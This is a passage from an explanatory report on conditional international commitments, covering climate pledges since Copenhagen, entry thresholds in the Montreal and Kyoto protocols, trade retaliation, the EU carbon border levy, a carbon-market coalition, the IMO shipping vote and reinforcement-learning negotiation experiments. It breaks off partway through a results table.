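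Australia and Norway tied their higher targets to the overall result of the negotiations. Australia offered an unconditional cut of 5% below its 2000 level. It would raise this to up to 15% under a global agreement that fell short of stabilising greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million or lower, and to 25% under an agreement capable of doing so. Norway offered a cut of 30% below its 1990 level, rising to 40% if the major emitters agreed on cuts in line with limiting warming to 2°C.

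| Party | Lower target for 2020 | Highest conditional target | Extra cut in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 20% | 30% | 557 million tonnes |
| Australia | 5% | 25% | 99 million tonnes |
| Norway | 30% | 40% | 5 million tonnes |

The last column applies the targets to the Commission's emissions data. Norway's extra 5 million tonnes would have made almost no difference to any other country, so the offer can't have given a self-interested government much reason to act. The offer might have set an example, or reassured Norwegians that they wouldn't make the largest sacrifice alone. Reassurance would fit the finding by Aklin and colleagues that conditions appeal mainly to voters at home.

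Australia's offer looks like a conditional commitment function with three steps, which should be less fragile than an all-or-nothing promise. But the middle step was "up to" 15%, so Australia could have moved from 5% to only 6% under a modest global agreement and still kept its word.

Neither Australia nor Norway adopted its highest target for 2020. Their pledges named no outside judge, so each government decided for itself whether its condition had been met. The conditions were demanding enough to explain the result without assuming bad faith. The Commission estimated that developed countries needed to cut emissions to 25% to 40% below 1990 levels to meet the 2°C goal, but even their highest pledges came to only 18%. If the procedure for combining offers had been applied, starting with every country at its highest bid, Australia's and Norway's top conditions would probably still have failed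 unless developing countries had made up the difference. It is unknown whether either government would have adopted its highest target if its condition had been met.

Japan also made its whole 25% cut depend on a fair framework with ambitious targets for all major economies, and didn't say what it would do otherwise. The Commission counted the full 25% in its low estimate of what developed countries had pledged, so even that estimate included cuts that Japan had promised only conditionally.

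Canada set the most precise condition. It pledged to align its target with the final American one "in enacted legislation", which tied the pledge to one country and one event that anyone could observe. But the American pledge depended on a climate bill then before Congress. Congress never passed the bill, so Canada had no enacted target to match.

Several pledges depended on one another, directly or through a global total, but the Copenhagen Accord only listed them and had no procedure for working out which could take effect together. The mechanisms that Heitzig and Reischmann designed depend on such a procedure, so the failure of these offers is only weak evidence against those mechanisms. The failure does count against the hope that governments can make conditional offers separately and rely on diplomacy to connect them.

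### Whether the EU's offer could have moved others

Even with a clearer condition, a pledge would have needed to offer a large enough reward. In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, Underdal and colleagues (2012) asked whether a major power such as the EU could use a conditional commitment to get the United States, China, India or Japan to do more. They estimated how emission cuts by one of these powers would change the others' costs of cutting, and then looked at domestic politics in the EU and the United States.

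They found that a cut by any of the powers lowers the others' costs and so widens the range of deals all of them could accept. But the savings seemed too small to change any one country's policy significantly. Emissions trading could lower total costs further, though it would also move wealth between countries. Domestic politics made agreement harder because it tended to give extra weight to powerful groups that would lose from stricter policy.

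In the two-country example, a lower cost may not be enough to bring mitigation to the efficient level. Suppose a cut by country 1 lowers country 2's mitigation cost by a tenth, from 0.3μ² to 0.27μ². Country 2's best choice for itself then rises from 0.30 to 0.33, still far below the efficient 0.6. A conditional offer can achieve more, but only if domestic opponents don't block the deal.

Events around Copenhagen are consistent with this pessimism. According to AFP, the other major industrialised powers did not reciprocate the EU's offer. The Commission noted that Canada and Russia had even weakened their earlier offers, Russia by lowering the bottom of its range from 20% to 15%. This does not prove that the EU's offer had no effect, because nobody knows what these countries would have pledged without it. Canada, at least, had another obvious reason to weaken its offer, since it wanted to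 stay in line with the United States.

### Conditional targets under the Paris Agreement

Offers like the EU's to cut emissions further if others do have become rare under the 2015 Paris Agreement, and Heitzig and colleagues say this has led to free-riding. Most conditional NDCs depend on international support instead. In the UN's 2024 review of NDCs, 69% of parties described their needs in terms of international support, according to Hindustan Times' *Climate commitments continue to miss key targets of the Paris Agreement*. Not all of these parties have conditional NDCs, because some described a need without making a target depend on it.

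Governments have since submitted a new round of NDCs, mostly with targets for 2035. Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) reports that the UN's 2026 synthesis report covers 127 of them, which represent 154 parties because the EU submits one for all its members. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had a new NDC, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision for that month's UN climate conference.

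Three estimates show roughly how much the conditional parts of the pledges would add to emissions cuts. The percentages are cuts in global emissions by 2035 compared with 2019.

| Estimate | Without conditional targets | With conditional targets |
|---|---|---|
| UN, 2025 | 10% | 14% |
| PBL, NDCs to March 2026 | 8–9% | 11–12% |
| UN, October 2026 | 6% | 9% |

The first row comes from allAfrica's *Global Emissions Could Fall 12 Percent By 2035 Under Current Climate Pledges*, and the second from *The new NDCs for 2035* by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. The latest UN figures are lower partly because they leave out the United States, which has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement (The Straits Times, *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed*, 2026).

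The UN's 6% may be a midpoint between the results with and without conditional targets, as its 2025 headline figure of 12% was. If so, the true difference in the last row is about 6 percentage points instead of 3. However, 3 is the safer estimate because PBL, which labels its two figures clearly, also finds a difference of about 3 points.

Three percent of 2019 emissions is roughly 1.6 billion tonnes a year, nearly three times the extra cut the EU offered in 2007. Even if donors met every request for support, most of the needed cuts would still be missing. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates that if countries fully implemented their conditional targets, emissions in 2035 would still be 16 billion tonnes above the path that keeps the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible, and 6 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below 2°C. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report*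 (2026) reprints these figures from UNEP's summary.

### Conditions that nobody can trigger

No particular country is responsible for providing most of the missing support. Suppose a developing country promises to cut its emissions by another 50 million tonnes a year if it receives "adequate international support". It thinks it needs $1 billion, which ten rich countries could provide by paying $100 million each. None of the ten is obliged to pay, and each can wait for the other nine, so the free-rider problem has moved from cutting emissions to paying for the cuts.

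If $600 million arrives, the country can say this isn't adequate. The donors can answer that it is, or that the country should at least make 60% of the cut. Without a stated amount, a deadline and someone with the authority to settle the argument, the country never has to act. Donors who foresee the argument have less reason to pay.

The country could instead promise to close two named coal plants within three years of a fund receiving $1 billion, with an independent trustee certifying the payment. The donors would still have to agree on how to split the contribution, but everyone would know when the country had to act. The Kyoto Protocol's entry-into-force rule also used a numerical condition, although it determined when the treaty took effect, not what a country received.

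Some pledges don't make clear whether they are conditional. In 2010, China and Brazil referred to articles of the UN climate convention that mention finance and technology transfer, and the Commission couldn't tell whether either country meant this as a condition. A government may prefer the ambiguity because it can ask for money without publicly admitting that it won't act otherwise.

The donors' main promise has the same defect. The draft decision of November 2026 restates developed countries' goal of "jointly" mobilising $100 billion a year in the context of "meaningful mitigation actions" by developing countries. The money and the action are thus each loosely conditional on the other. According to the draft, developed countries exceeded $100 billion in each year from 2022 to 2024, but a collective total doesn't show whether any one developing country has received enough to meet its own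 condition.

Broader measures of climate finance are even less useful for judging how donors responded to conditional pledges, because they include private investment, little of which can count as a donor's response. The Straits Times reports that the global total averaged $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, and private investment, including households' spending on electric cars, drove much of the growth.

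The UN's higher estimate assumes that every condition holds and that every country then delivers, so it is not a forecast. Governments also miss unconditional targets, so the lower estimate is not a guaranteed minimum.

### How credible the pledges are

The clearest recent failure is the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which began in January 2025 and took effect a year later. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* treats this as abandoning the commitments the country made in 2021 and 2024. A pledge conditional on American cuts would have released the country that made it at that point. Most NDCs contain no such condition, so on paper the other countries' targets did not change.

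The withdrawal also distorted a common measure of credibility, the gap between what governments have pledged and what their current policies would achieve. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's finding that this gap appears to have narrowed, largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge. Governments otherwise made little overall progress in matching their policies to their pledges.

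Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects warming of 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. Adding their long-term targets lowers the figure to 2.1°C. The small gap between the first two figures could mean that governments mostly keep their near-term promises, but it could also reflect weak targets. Climate Action Tracker replaces any target that is weaker than a country's existing policies with the level those policies would reach, so a weak target can't widen the gap. Near-term pledges may be believable mainly because many of them require little beyond what governments already plan, while the more ambitious pledges aren't due for decades.

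In the 2024 review, 48% of parties reported that they had built their NDC targets into domestic legislation, regulation or planning. That figure combines all three, although a planning document is much easier to drop than a law.

International enforcement is weaker still. Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) describes a July 2026 meeting of the committee that oversees compliance with the Paris Agreement. Forty-five countries had still not submitted the NDC due in February 2025, and 12 of them had ignored repeated requests for an explanation. The committee responded by inviting those 12 to its next meeting. If it can do no more than this about a missing document, it cannot be expected to rule on whether a donor has paid enough or a rival has made a comparable cut.

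### A matching promise between AI companies

In September 2026, two competing AI developers made promises that resemble a simple matching commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators without waiting for its competitors to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged that his company would match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported that month in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. The sequence suggests that Anthropic's announcement prompted OpenAI's, but OpenAI might have been considering the step anyway. The report does not establish whether either company has since kept its promise. Outsiders could check this most easily if both companies published who the evaluators are, what they may examine and when they start.

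## The record of treaties with entry thresholds, trade measures and clubs

The conditional pledges governments have made since Copenhagen have done little to change what a country gains by joining or loses by staying out. Governments have designed other agreements to change these incentives directly. Some take effect only once enough parties have joined. Others restrict trade with outsiders, pay poorer members' costs, or let members withdraw a benefit from one that breaks its commitments.

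### The Montreal Protocol

In September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The protocol first required rich countries to halve their use by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required them to stop almost completely by 1996. It could take effect only after at least 11 parties, together accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

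The threshold meant that the first countries to ratify would not have to act alone. Once the protocol was in force, the threshold gave other countries no reason to join, but trade restrictions did. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also banned imports from those countries of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but dropped the idea as impractical. Countries outside the protocol were exempt if they could show that they were meeting the same limits.

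As in the club simulations, each new member of the Montreal Protocol made staying out more costly, because members restricted trade with non-members. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions were essential to the protocol's nearly universal membership. Members also had a reason to carry out the threat to restrict trade, because CFC production could otherwise have moved to countries outside the protocol. Manufacturers in member countries wanted the restrictions for the same reason.

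Developing countries used few CFCs and wanted cheap refrigeration. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years, but China and India still stayed out. In London in 1990, members agreed to create a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Donors promised $160 million over three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Unlike the EU's offer to cut emissions by 30%, this promise named the countries and the amount, so there was little room to dispute whether its condition had been met.

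The London amendment also made poorer members' obligations depend on money and technology from richer ones, much as conditional national climate targets do. Unlike those targets, it provides a procedure for when a member considers the support inadequate. The member can notify the protocol's secretariat, and the members must then decide what to do. Until they meet, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country.

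### The dispute over cheap substitutes

The Montreal Protocol may have succeeded mainly because the cuts it required were cheap. Barrett reproduces US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that put the cost to the United States at $21 billion and the benefits at $3,575 billion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,363 billion, about 65 times the cost. In terms of the two-country example, the United States' selfish choice was already close to the efficient one, so it hardly needed a promise from any other country.

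In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that by 1989 many countries had cut their CFC emissions by more than the Montreal Protocol required. They concluded that the protocol largely codified cuts that governments were willing to make anyway. However, governments had signed it two years earlier and companies knew that limits were coming, so some of those early cuts may have resulted from the agreement.

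The agreement may also be partly responsible for the low price of substitutes. Companies had little reason to develop alternatives while CFCs were cheap and legal. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the protocol's expert panels helped industry find and spread alternatives, many of which worked better than expected.

The American estimates explain US leadership better than they explain why other countries followed. Countries with low CFC use, growing demand and fewer people at high risk of skin cancer had much less to gain. Trade restrictions and the fund probably mattered most for these countries, and cheap substitutes made the fund affordable. Carbon dioxide is a harder case because the payments would have to be far larger, and a ban on trade in everything made with fossil fuels would stop most trade.

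### Kyoto's threshold

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including enough developed countries to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced 36% of those emissions and Russia 17%. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining developed countries accounted for 64%, or 47% without Russia, so the protocol could not take effect unless Russia joined.

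In the five-person example, a threshold of four makes each of the four members essential. Kyoto's threshold made Russia essential in the same way, so Russia could demand concessions in return for ratifying. In 2001, the other governments nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for its forests, from 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004, the EU and Russia agreed on their terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said Russia would move faster towards ratifying Kyoto. Russia ratified it that November.

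Russia's emissions had fallen so far since 1990 that its target required no further cuts. The threshold counted the emissions of the countries that joined, regardless of their targets.

| Agreement | Threshold | Opened | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 parties with two-thirds of world consumption | 1987 | January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, with 55% of developed countries' emissions | 1997 | February 2005 |
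| Kyoto's second period | Three-quarters of Kyoto's parties | 2012 | 31 December 2020 |
| US interstate compact on the popular vote | States with 270 of 538 electoral votes | 2007 | Not yet |

Kyoto's second set of targets covered 2013 to 2020, but the amendment containing them became legally binding only on the last day of that period. Some countries had applied it voluntarily before then.

### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

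A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. If it emitted 100 million tonnes too much, its next allowance would shrink by 130 million tonnes. This resembles the rule for making up shortfalls that Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou later studied, with interest added. But that rule assumes that later obligations already exist. Kyoto's members still had to negotiate theirs, so a country expecting the penalty could ask for an allowance 130 million tonnes larger to offset it, or refuse a second target altogether. A country that exceeded its limit would also lose the right to sell emission permits, but this affected only countries with permits to sell.

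Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were more than 15% above it. The government said buying enough permits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. In December 2011 Canada gave the required year's notice, and its withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. It paid no penalty, and Kyoto provided hardly any benefits that the other members could take away from a country that left.

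In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016), Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found that all 36 countries that took full part met their obligations, nine of them only by using credits or permits from elsewhere. The collapse of Soviet-era industry and the 2008 financial crisis made compliance much easier. The penalty therefore had little effect on most countries' compliance, and it did not stop the one country that faced a large bill from withdrawing.

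### The US interstate compact

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact has a better rule about late withdrawal. Its members promise to give all their votes in the Electoral College, which formally chooses the US president, to the candidate with the most votes nationwide. The promise binds them only when they together hold at least 270 electoral votes, enough to decide the election. Maryland was the first to join, in 2007. When Maine joined in April 2024, membership reached 17 states and the District of Columbia, with 209 electoral votes, 61 short of the threshold.

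A member state can leave at any time, but a withdrawal made in the last six months of a president's term doesn't take effect until the next president has qualified for office, so a state can't escape an election result it dislikes by leaving. The Kyoto Protocol had a longer notice period, but it ended before countries had to settle their accounts.

The threshold protects states that join early, but it can't make the reform attractive to states that don't want it. All the members in 2024 voted for the Democratic candidate that year, and politicians elsewhere may believe the existing system helps their party or gives their state more influence.

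Once the compact's members have 270 electoral votes, the remaining states' electors cannot change the result, whereas countries outside a climate treaty can go on adding emissions. Nobody knows whether the compact would survive its first use, since opponents say it needs the consent of Congress and would certainly challenge it in court.

### Tariff cuts that a partner can take back

Tariff agreements solve the problem that Kyoto had with Canada. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries signed in 1947, governments exchange tariff cuts and promise not to go above the new levels. One country might lower its tariff on machinery in return for its partner lowering the tariff on wheat. If it later raises the machinery tariff and the two can't agree on compensation, its partner may withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions", for example by raising its wheat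 tariff.

Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger explain in *An Economic Theory of GATT* (1999) that when a large importer raises a tariff to push foreign prices down, an equivalent tariff in response cancels its gain. Equivalence also limits the response, so one broken promise does not have to end the agreement.

In March 2002, the United States put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which had taken over the GATT rules in 1995, ruled against the tariffs. The EU prepared duties on about $2.2 billion of American exports, including citrus fruit from Florida, a politically important state. President Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003. The EU could target American exporters while keeping its trade agreements with other countries.

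The remedy was slow, however. American steelmakers had protection for 21 months, and the ruling gave foreign producers nothing for their losses. Small countries also have markets too small for their retaliation to hurt. In 2007 Antigua and Barbuda won the right to retaliate against the United States in a dispute over online gambling, with little effect. In December 2019 the WTO's appeal body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. Governments that lose a case can still appeal, but the body cannot hear them.

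GATT also has a free-rider problem, because a tariff cut generally benefits even members that gave nothing in return. Negotiators limited this by bargaining over each product with its main supplier, which would receive most of the benefit.

### How the EU border levy credits foreign carbon prices

The EU's carbon border levy, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), links trade to climate policy product by product. Since January 2026, importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have had to pay for the emissions from producing these goods, at a price linked to the EU's emissions trading system. They can deduct any carbon price the producer has paid abroad.

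Suppose that making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of CO₂, the EU price is $85 per tonne of CO₂, and we ignore the free permits that EU producers still receive, which reduce the levy. The importer owes $170 per tonne of steel. If the steelmaker has paid $10 per tonne of CO₂ at home, the importer owes $150. If the steelmaker's government raises its price to $85, the importer owes nothing, and the $170 goes to that government instead of the EU.

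The CBAM carbon price deduction depends on what the producer paid. HSF Kramer's *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM* describes two ways to claim it. An importer can use the actual price, minus any rebate, if an independent person certifies it. From 2027, the Commission will also set default prices for other countries. Under draft rules from June 2026, an importer that declares a product's actual emissions could choose either method, but one that relies on default emissions would have to use the default price, according to Global ELR's *European Commission publishes draft implementing rules on CBAM carbon price deductions* (2026).

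Fastmarkets' *EU draft lays down rules on how prices paid abroad affect CBAM* reports that the draft counts only binding taxes, levies, fees and trading systems, and caps the use of carbon credits traded under the Paris Agreement at 10%. The European Union fully exempts countries from the levy if they use its trading system or have fully linked their own to it, provided that they actually charge the carbon price on the exported goods.

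This resembles a conditional pledge because the levy falls by a dollar for every dollar the producer pays at home. But the incentive applies only to goods sold to the EU. If a country sells five of every 100 tonnes of its steel there, raising its carbon price from $10 to $85 lets it keep $750 that the EU would have collected. Its steelmakers also pay $14,250 more on the remaining 95 tonnes. That money stays in the country too, but the steelmakers may lose customers to rivals who pay no carbon price.

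### Whether the levy has led others to price carbon

The European Commission's *How EU climate diplomacy is driving carbon pricing around the world* says that the levy encourages partners to develop their own carbon pricing. It reports that the share of global emissions with a carbon price rose from 24% in 2024 to 28% in 2025. Türkiye passed a law to set up a trading system, India and Brazil worked on theirs, and China confirmed that its system would expand from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium.

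The timing and the choice of industries fit the Commission's explanation. China's three new industries are all subject to the levy, and Türkiye sells a large share of its exports to the EU. EU officials describe a levy that collects no money as the best outcome, because every exporter would already be paying a comparable carbon price at home. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that the institute's own work has linked the recent surge in carbon pricing to the levy.

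But it is unclear how much of the growth in coverage the levy caused. China was already planning to include more industries when the EU proposed the levy in 2021, so the levy may have affected when China expanded coverage more than whether it did. The Commission also has an interest in crediting its own policy. A better test would compare countries that sell a lot of steel or cement to the EU with similar countries that sell little, before and after the announcement.

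Coverage is also a poor measure of effort. The Global Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions to Practice* (2026), a summary of work at Harvard and MIT, estimates that Chinese steelmakers faced an effective carbon cost close to zero in 2025 because the government gave away nearly all the permits. Under the rebate rule, exporters in such a system would get almost no deduction. The levy has probably encouraged some governments to set up carbon markets sooner, but so far there is much less evidence that it has made them charge high prices.

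### The Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets

Brazil used its presidency of the 2025 UN climate conference, COP30, to propose an Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets. In a compliance market, the law requires companies to take part. Environmental Defense Fund's *Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets Adopted at Belém Climate Summit* lists ten countries and the EU as the first to endorse the coalition's declaration. The total later rose to 17 countries and the EU, which together produce around 40% of global emissions.

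The declaration, Ministério da Fazenda's *Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets*, is about 400 words long. Its signatories intend to exchange experience on carbon pricing, on measuring and verifying emissions, and on offsets (credits for emission cuts made elsewhere). They will "explore options" for making their markets work together in the long term. The declaration contains no trade measure, minimum carbon price or penalty. Salata Institute's *Harvard-MIT research shapes COP30 initiative on carbon market integration* (2025) says the members had agreed to discuss "carbon pricing and trade rules", but the declaration includes no agreement to discuss trade rules.

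Brazil, China and the EU signed the terms of reference of the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets in Florence on 7 May 2026, according to Xinhua's report the next day, *China ready to help develop OCCCM into open, inclusive cooperation platform* (2026). The coalition's website gives 26 May, which is probably an error. Any country with a nationwide carbon tax or trading system can join, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU, Brazil and China launch coalition to boost integrity and effectiveness*. Germany and New Zealand were the first to join.

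On 14 September, the coalition met in Wuhan and adopted a work plan for 2026 to 2030 and rules for its secretariat. The World Resources Institute attended as an observer and urged the coalition to recruit more developing countries and test ideas in voluntary pilot projects (WRI, 2026). Indonesia and South Korea joined on 16 November at COP31, the UN climate conference, bringing the membership from 11 to 13 (张 and 王, 2026, *碳排放权交易市场开放联盟通过《COP31宣言》*, Xinhua). At that meeting, the members also adopted another declaration and divided up the secretariat's work, with China leading on technical guidance, Brazil on administration and the EU on external relations.

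Eight of the 18 original endorsers had not become full members by then. Most of the eight are small or poor countries, but they include Chile and Mexico, which already have carbon taxes. This is some reason to be cautious about counting signatures, since membership requires little more than having a carbon market and talking about it. Coalition theory predicts that an agreement that requires so little can attract many members without changing their emissions much. The coalition's technical work could still be useful, because governments can't make a promise depend on one another's carbon prices until they agree how to measure those prices.

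### What a stronger coalition would need

The Global Climate Policy Project at Harvard and MIT helped develop the idea behind the coalition and is now one of its observers. *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice*, which the project published in September 2026, proposes a stronger version of the coalition. The project's working group includes Axel Ockenfels, who tested uniform commitments in Munich, and Dustin Tingley, who studied how voters respond to other countries' actions.

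Members would agree on a minimum carbon price in certain heavy industries and charge imports from non-members for their carbon content. Poorer countries that joined would get finance, technology and better access to members' markets. Their minimum price could be lower, or all members could adopt the same one, such as $25 per tonne, with poorer countries given longer to reach it. Members could also set a separate benchmark for each country, since Brazil has plentiful hydropower while Indonesia depends heavily on coal.

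The project proposes comparing systems by their effective carbon cost, the average amount that regulated companies pay per tonne after free permits and other concessions. In 2025, the official carbon price was roughly $85 in the EU and $10 in China. For steel, the effective cost was about $35 in the EU and close to zero in China, so the gap was about $35 instead of $75.

Effective cost measures the burden on companies well, but not their incentive to cut emissions. Suppose a steelworks emits 100 tonnes and receives free permits for 60. At a price of $85 per tonne, it pays $3,400, or an average of $34 per tonne. If it emits one tonne less while its free permits stay the same, it still saves the full $85. Effective costs may also not stay similar, because the EU is phasing out free permits as it phases in the border levy. If European steelmakers paid $85 on every tonne and Chinese ones still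 paid almost nothing, the gap in effective cost would be wider than the current gap in official prices.

The project also modelled what would happen if all 18 endorsers adopted its policies for steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser:

- Emissions would fall by 557 to 584 million tonnes a year, about 15 times the reduction from current policies. This is 1.1% of global greenhouse gas emissions, and about as much as the EU's unused offer to move from 20% to 30%.
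- Members would collect about $145 billion a year, nearly all of it from their own industries.
- Prices in member countries would rise by between 0.6% and 4.2%, depending on the product, and output would fall by no more than 2.5%.

These figures assume that the 18 take part, so they can't show whether the proposed rewards are large enough to bring them in. The proposed charge on outsiders depends on the carbon content of their goods, and in the club models charges of this kind give a country only a weak reason to join. Market access and finance would therefore have to provide much of the incentive.

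Members would also have to decide how far a country's effective cost could fall below its benchmark before they stopped treating it as comparable. The EU's conditional offer of 2007 left the word "comparable" undefined and never took effect. The project suggests standard reporting, independent technical review and discussion among members, but leaves the cut-off to the members. A country just below the cut-off would have a strong interest in where they set it.

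### Pressure against joining: the shipping vote

A climate club penalizes countries for staying out, but a powerful outsider can also penalize them for joining. In April 2025, a majority at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, approved the Net-Zero Framework. It would limit the emissions intensity of fuel used by large ocean-going ships, which produce over 85% of the sector's emissions. Ships that missed the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would be used to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries.

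The framework would have left little room for free-riding. Countries that apply the IMO's pollution rules must not give more favourable treatment in their ports to ships from countries that do not. An opponent could not protect its shipowners by refusing to take part, so it had a strong reason to block the framework.

Governments met in October 2025 to adopt the plan, but voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year instead. Adjourning needed only a simple majority, rather than the two-thirds required for adoption. The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet* reports that President Trump had threatened sanctions against countries that voted for the plan. Saudi Arabia and Russia also opposed it.

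In the two-country example, each country gains 0.027 when both move from 0.3 to 0.6. If an outsider can make a country lose more than that for agreeing, the country does better to refuse. Small countries that trade heavily with the United States could face such a loss even if the framework itself would benefit them. But we can't tell from the vote how many governments changed sides because of the threats, since some already disliked the charge on emissions and others may have wanted more time.

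Negotiators still had not settled their differences after meeting for five days in November 2026, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). The IMO then extended its main committee meeting into the day reserved for resuming the adjourned session. Carbon Brief's *UPDATED* (2026) reports that governments approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks. The text reopens the targets and would let shipping companies invest in projects that cut emissions, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund.

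*IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the original framework is technically still under consideration. Talks are due to resume in April 2027, and the rules are now unlikely to take effect before 2029, two years later than planned. Tonga warned that the remaining disagreements could prove "insurmountable" at the next meeting too.

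## Experiments with artificial agents

Governments can't repeat the shipping vote to see whether the plan would have passed under different rules, but researchers can make this kind of comparison with software agents. Rules that work for software agents may not work for governments, though. The experiments use two kinds of agent. Reinforcement-learning agents start without a strategy, try actions and gradually favour those that earn more reward. Language-model agents run on the kind of model behind chatbots and get the rules as written instructions.

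### Step-shaped offers in a climate simulation

In 2023, Heitzig and colleagues entered their conditional commitment mechanism in a competition to design negotiations for RICE-N, a simulation of the world's economy and climate. Each region is a reinforcement-learning agent. Every five years in the simulation, the agents negotiate and then decide how much to cut emissions, how much to save and what tariffs to charge.

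Each agent submitted a commitment function, usually with no more than four steps. Each step paired an offer with the threshold at which it would apply. Offers could cover mitigation, consumption and tariffs. The thresholds referred to global averages, which are easier to learn from than the actions of each region. A tariff offer set a ceiling that fell as the exporter mitigated more. If a region offered a value of 0.8 and its trading partner mitigated at 0.5, its tariff on that partner could be at most 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The software then found the largest commitments that satisfied everyone's conditions, and no agent could do less than it had committed to.

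The researchers also tried the competition's learning algorithm on the two-country example, where conditional offers can raise the combined payoff from 1.442 to 1.496. The learning agents reached about 1.47, which was significantly better than no negotiation, but they achieved only about half of the possible gain. Their offers did not form the strong equilibrium that the theory predicts.

If both countries mitigated at the same rate, a total of 1.47 would correspond to a rate of either 0.39 or 0.81. The higher rate is possible because the agents sometimes ended up mitigating more than was worthwhile. An agent that has offered too much can't simply withdraw the offer, because its obligation may then fall to zero. It first has to add a smaller offer, but it gets no reward for doing so because the smaller offer has no effect until the larger one is withdrawn.

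Heitzig's group tried several remedies:

- Agents ranked their offers, so that they could return to a lower level of mitigation more easily. This helped somewhat in small groups but not in large ones.
- An automatic vote combined the agents' rankings.
- Agents could replace their favourite offer with an average of the others' favourites.
- Agents cared about the whole group's payoff early in training and only about their own by the end. This did not significantly improve the final payoffs.

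In RICE-N itself, the results were mixed and inconclusive, and the researchers declined to use them as evidence for the mechanism. They suspected that the learning algorithm was at fault, but the rules of the competition did not let them change it. One problem is that all the agents learn at once, so a good offer earns nothing until the others have learned to respond to it, and by then the agent that made it may have stopped offering it.

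That explanation is plausible, because a much simpler learning rule had quickly found good outcomes in Heitzig's earlier simulations. But two agents failed to find the best outcome even in a game that a person can solve by hand. So proving that a good equilibrium exists doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to reach it.

### Later climate simulations

Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, reported better results from RICE-N with two other protocols. In one, regions negotiated in pairs. The other was a simple climate club that drew on Nordhaus's proposal and the EU's border levy. Both significantly reduced warming compared with no negotiation, with a small loss of production and a more equal division of the costs.

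A climate club needs tariffs that harm the regions they target, but RICE-N's tariffs may not have done so. *AI4GCC* (2023), by another team in the competition, found that tariffs barely affected a region's reward in the version that team used. Limiting imports from a region even seemed to help it. If the later version behaved the same way, the club must have worked for some reason other than fear of tariffs.

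Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, studied penalties for breaking commitments. Four identical agents made climate policy for each year from 2016 to 2085. Every year, each agent could propose a deal to each of the others, promising one level of effort on methane and requesting another in return, which the other agent could accept or reject. Agents then chose their policies freely, but incurred a penalty if they did less than the most demanding commitment they had accepted. The penalty applied even if their partner had also fallen short, so the promises were conditional on acceptance but not on compliance.

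The table gives the range over three training runs at each penalty level, with medium climate damage. Costs include climate damage and the agents' spending on climate policy, but not the penalties.

| Penalty | Group's total cost | Average methane effort accepted (0 to 1) | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2–89.5 | not reported | 1.54–1.56°C |
| Low | 85.1–85.9 | 0.11–0.68 | 1.47–1.48°C |
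| Medium | 85.3–85.6 | 0.19–0.83 | 1.47°C |
| High | 85.7–88.5 | 0–0.32 | 1.47–1.48°C |

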